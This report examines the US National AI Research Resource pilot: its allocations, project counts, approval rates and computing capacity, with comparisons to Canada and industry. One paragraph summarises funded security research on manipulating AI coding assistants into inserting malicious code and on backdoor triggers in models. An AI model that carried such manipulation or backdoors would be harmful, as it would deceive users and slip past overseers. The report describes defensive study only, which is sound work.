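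If it was for each project, one team could have received more than 200 times as much as the team in the model-credit example. Microsoft accepted proposals until September 15, 2025, and the projects ran from October 1, 2025, to June 15, 2026. A team with the full amount would have had to use about $400,000 in credits a month.

Other partnerships have started more slowly. OpenMined received several proposals after the track opened in August 2025, but the Allocations Working Group did not approve any until around March 2026. The first approved project, with a professor at Indiana University, is building a tool to remove identifying details from medical records.

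### What researchers owe in return

Research teams must be able to publish all their results, and the organizers expect them to make their data, code and other products public as far as possible. A team that expects to create something it can sell must ask its supplier whether the terms allow this. The pilot's website lists each project's leader, institution, title and abstract, so competitors can see what a team is working on before it publishes.

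Researchers have little reporting to do. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* tells them to expect to write two or three paragraphs after one month and again after six months, and a three-page report at the end. Teams in the first call wrote their second update after three months because their projects were shorter.

The 12-month limit is a bigger constraint for a doctoral student or a lab with a long research program. Teams can hold more than one allocation and can ask for a supplement to an existing one. Columbia suggests using the pilot for the part of a larger program that could produce results within a year, while the rest continues on computing time from ACCESS.

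Suppliers also track each team's usage and report it to the pilot, which may share the figures with funding agencies and researchers. If a team doesn't use its allocation in a timely way, the organizers can reduce it. A team that requests too much therefore risks losing some of its allocation later, even if the reviewers don't notice the excess. A team could also lose computing time it needs because a new student arrived late.

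## How many projects were supported, and how much demand went unmet

The pilot grew from 35 projects in May 2024 to more than 800 in September 2026. The published totals cover the whole pilot. They count a small test and a year of large-scale training as one project each, and they exclude everyone the pilot turned away.

### The project count

The first figure in the table comes from the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). Apon (2026), in *Resources and Funding Opportunites for Research and Education*, gave a total of more than 620 projects in January 2026. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (March 2026) gives "more than 600", which is probably the same count, rounded.

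| Date | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 35 | First-round projects | Department of Energy |
| April 2025 | 350 | Approved projects | Antypas |
| September 2025 | Over 400 | Projects | NSF |
| January 2026 | Over 620 | Projects | Apon |
| March 2026 | Over 600 | Research teams | NSF |
| September 2026 | Over 800 | Research projects | NSF |
| September 2026 | About 900 | Research teams and educators | Bruch |

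The jump from 400 to 620 projects in four months looks too fast. NSF's "over 400" may already have been out of date, or Apon's total may include the 61 classrooms listed beside it. Growth was steadier over longer periods, at about 29 projects a month between the first awards and April 2025 and about 26 a month from then until September 2026. A limited supply of machines or reviewers could explain this steady pace, but so could a leveling off in applications.

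A full research project lasts up to 12 months, so at 26 new projects a month, only about 300 are likely to be running at once.

Bruch's figure of about 900 is higher than NSF's because it includes educators. The 61 classrooms that Apon counted in January would explain much of the gap, and the pilot has probably added more classrooms since.

### What the projects produced

At the end of March 2025, Antypas counted 266 projects supported by agencies and 172 supported by industry. Together these make 438, which is 88 more than the 350 approved projects, so at least 88 projects, a quarter of the total, had support from both. At most half of all projects received company support.

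Several projects deal with the security of language models. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting malicious code while its output still looked normal. NSF reports that the team uncovered a new security risk: attackers can target the assistant itself instead of the software it writes. A University of Washington team worked on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The main result, given in the project's title, is that a defense's success in removing a backdoor depends on the objective used in the model's initial training.

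The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University, uses the DeltaAI machine in Illinois to support interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model reaches its answers. Antypas says it lets scientists examine and alter the insides of models with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One allocation to this shared service could support many research groups that would never apply to the pilot themselves. In March 2026, NSF still described most of these benefits in the future tense.

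Researchers at the University of Rochester improved a system for detecting faked audio and video. They also identified a harder case, in which someone alters only part of a recording, and built the PartialEdit dataset to study it. Cornell researchers used a small start-up allocation to create KnotGym, a simulated environment in which AI systems try to tie and untie knots. The systems did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex. The team presented the work at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

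It is harder to tell how much of this depended on the pilot. NSF says the access made research possible for "many teams" that would otherwise have found it difficult or impossible, but gives no number. Some teams in the pilot already had substantial support. For example, the Iowa State group that trained a pest-identification model on 134 million captioned images belongs to a national AI institute.

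Research on computing and citations doesn't settle the question either. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that papers with more computing tended to have more citations and more national funding. This is only a correlation, and successful researchers may find it easier to get both grants and GPUs. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches a more skeptical conclusion from papers at leading language processing conferences.

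A proper evaluation would compare successful applicants with similar teams that the pilot turned down. NSF said in its evaluation plan for fiscal year 2026 that it would evaluate the pilot, but one of the two questions it was considering was limited to what lessons from a single priority area could inform the design of the full NAIRR.

### How many requests succeeded

*Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) reports that researchers submitted more than 150 requests in the first call. The agencies announced 35 awards, so less than 24 percent of requests succeeded. By April 2025, the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350, or less than 59 percent.

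The second figure understates how much the approval rate rose after the first call. If both totals include that call, the pilot approved about 315 of the next 450 requests, or 70 percent. The broader call had made the companies' resources available, so the pilot had more to give out.

The true success rate was probably higher, because some of the 600 requests were still waiting for a decision. Researchers were submitting about 40 a month, and most waited six to ten weeks, so perhaps 80 were pending. Without those, the overall rate rises to about 67 percent and the rate after the first call to about 85 percent. These rough estimates suggest that the pilot turned down relatively few applicants after the first call.

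A proposal can be refused because of its own faults, even when the pilot has GPUs available. The common mistakes that Dahan and colleagues warn applicants about are all of this kind, such as failing to show how the team calculated its request. The total may also count a team twice if it fixes the problem and reapplies.

Unmet demand is therefore more likely to take two forms that an approval rate doesn't measure. One is reduced awards, since the matching committee can cut a request to fit the available machines, and a team that gets half of what it requested still counts as one approved project.

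Unmet demand also includes people who never applied. While the first call was open, NSF asked the public how they would use the NAIRR, and about 1,000 people from nearly every state responded. Of these, 390 would apply AI in another field, 295 would do AI research, and 244 were instructors. Some of these people may not have been eligible or ready to apply, but the number of responses was more than six times the number of requests.

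*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which the typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Most such researchers would have a reason to apply. But between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the category with the most research activity, accounted for about 71 percent of the users of national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

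Those years end just before the pilot began, so they don't show who uses it now. The pilot had reached every state by January 2026, up from 42 in April 2025, but a state's projects can all be at its largest university. Researchers with grants also have an easier route through review. By April 2025, the pilot's users had funding from 11 federal agencies and from foundations and non-profits.

### What Canada's figures add

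A better measure of unmet demand would compare the amount of computing researchers requested with the amount they received. NSF's headline figures for the pilot are project counts. Canada reports both amounts for its national research computers, which serve all the sciences.

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) measures GPUs in "reference GPU units" (RGUs), which give more weight to faster chips. An RGU-year is one unit for a full year.

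| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU capacity (RGU-years) | 6,164 | 19,475 |
| Requested | 23,990 | 43,862 |
| Awarded | 5,022 | 13,673 |
| Share of request awarded | 21% | 31% |

Canada more than tripled its GPU capacity in a year, and requests rose by 83 percent. Even if the Alliance had awarded all of its capacity, it would have met only 44 percent of the capacity researchers requested. It reserves some for people without an award, who can run jobs when machines are free.

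The shortage is specific to GPUs. In the same competition, researchers received 84 percent of the conventional processor time they requested and 85 percent of the storage.

But the Alliance also warns that applicants find it hard to estimate how many GPUs they need, and that they usually ask for too many and then underuse them. So some of the 69 percent that Canada did not award was more than applicants needed. Applicants may also inflate their requests if they expect a cut.

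This shows why a high approval rate can coexist with a serious shortage, but it doesn't give a percentage for the United States, where the pilot has different machines and rules. If the pilot approved 85 percent of requests but gave each approved team a third of the GPU-hours it wanted, the project count would be the same as if each had received the full amount.

### How much computing the pilot has

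In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated the pilot's computing power by adding up the maximum speeds of the six computing resources on offer that April. The total was 3.77 exaFLOPS, equivalent to about 5,000 H100 GPUs.

Summit, a Department of Energy supercomputer, supplied 87.5 percent of that, and the department planned to retire it that October. Summit was also a poor fit for most applicants, because projects had to need at least a fifth of the machine. The other five resources together amounted to about 625 H100s.

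CSET's estimate assumes that every chip works at full speed, which almost never happens because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At full speed, the six resources together could have trained GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, in 64 days, though no project could have had all six to itself. At 40 percent of full speed, the training would have taken 160 days, compared with the 95 days that CSET gives for OpenAI's own training run.

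The pilot's projects received only a small part of this capacity, because the machines had other users. CSET estimated that the pilot had allocated its projects a total of 3.2 yottaFLOPs, or 3.2 trillion trillion calculations, by mid-2024. The six resources could have done that much work in about ten days at full speed. The total equals roughly 1.2 million H100-hours, not much more than the million hours that Voltage Park later pledged on its own. CSET left out 750,000 hours that the pilot had not yet assigned to a particular machine, so the real total was higher.

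Dahan and colleagues' January 2026 list of available machines does not include Summit, though NSF still mentions it among the partners' contributions. The 1,360 H100-class GPUs on the list are more than twice what the pilot had in 2024 without Summit, and about 27 percent of what it had with Summit. The pilot also offers older GPUs and the companies' clouds. Divided among about 300 active projects, the 1,360 GPUs would come to four or five each, similar to what a typical academic in the 2024 survey already had. Pilot projects must share these GPUs with other users, though many projects need only model credits or a few weeks on a GPU.

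Universities have an amount of hardware comparable to the pilot's, but in smaller clusters. The National Research Platform, which pools equipment from campuses and other organizations, had more than 1,400 GPUs at 84 organizations in January 2026, according to Apon. These GPUs are of many types, so together they are probably less powerful than the pilot's 1,360 newer chips. The platform already supports 15 of the pilot's classrooms. It also offers to manage institutions' own AI equipment, which helps colleges that can buy a server but have nobody to run it.

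The gap with industry is far larger. CSET noted that Meta planned to have more than 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. The pilot's 1,360 are less than 0.4 percent of that, and even this understates the gap, because the pilot's count is a year newer than Meta's.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) now measures leading AI labs' contracted computing in gigawatts of electrical power. If each H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the pilot's 1,360 would draw about two megawatts, or one five-hundredth of a gigawatt.

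Most of the pilot's researchers are not trying to compete with Meta. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a machine in Texas, according to Bates, and the Cornell team needed only a start-up allocation. The gap with Meta matters most for researchers who want to study how leading models learn, because they would have to train models of similar size. After the pilot's first year, Antypas concluded that groups might need to form consortia and pool their resources for the largest projects.

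### Whether GPUs are the main obstacle

More GPUs would not help a researcher who can't use them or has no suitable data. NSF's lessons from the first year support this. Antypas called accessing trusted data and combining it from different sources "central challenges", and reported strong demand for workshops and training. Researchers also wanted faster, more interactive access and secure systems for sensitive data.

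In comments that NSF collected in 2024, some researchers said they lacked computing power, and others described different problems. One wrote that their university barely had enough computing "to train the smallest models", and another said computation was the only barrier, because the students could solve everything else themselves. A third was just starting to use AI and needed "a lot of guidance". A fourth was struggling to combine data from different states, each with its own format and request process. Antypas presented these as examples and did not say how common each problem was.

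*Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025), which draws on roundtable discussions with experts, describes students who want to do interesting projects but lack GPUs, even at colleges with computing centers, where researchers use most of the machines. Free online notebooks help with basic exercises but can't handle more advanced work. One expert said GPU clusters "by themselves are not enough" because someone has to know how to use them, and called for professional staff to help faculty.

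A fifth of the partners' resources sat idle in April 2025, although the pilot had turned some applicants away by then, which also suggests that hardware is only part of the problem. Some of the idle resources were probably unfamiliar chips or specialized software, which a team can't easily substitute for the NVIDIA GPUs it already knows.

For experienced teams, though, GPUs do seem to be the limit. A Carnegie Mellon group is developing ways to measure wounded soldiers' heart rates remotely with cameras and radar. It used two-thirds of its computing time on the Bridges-2 machine in Pittsburgh to train its first algorithms, then asked for more time and storage to work with larger datasets.

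Training newcomers would have the same effect in the long run, because some of them would go on to apply for research allocations. Teaching them takes little computing power by comparison. In Dahan and colleagues' model request for a course, 150 students each need 20 hours on half an A100 for a final project. The whole class would use 1,500 A100-hours, as much as three of the 200 training runs in the model research request.
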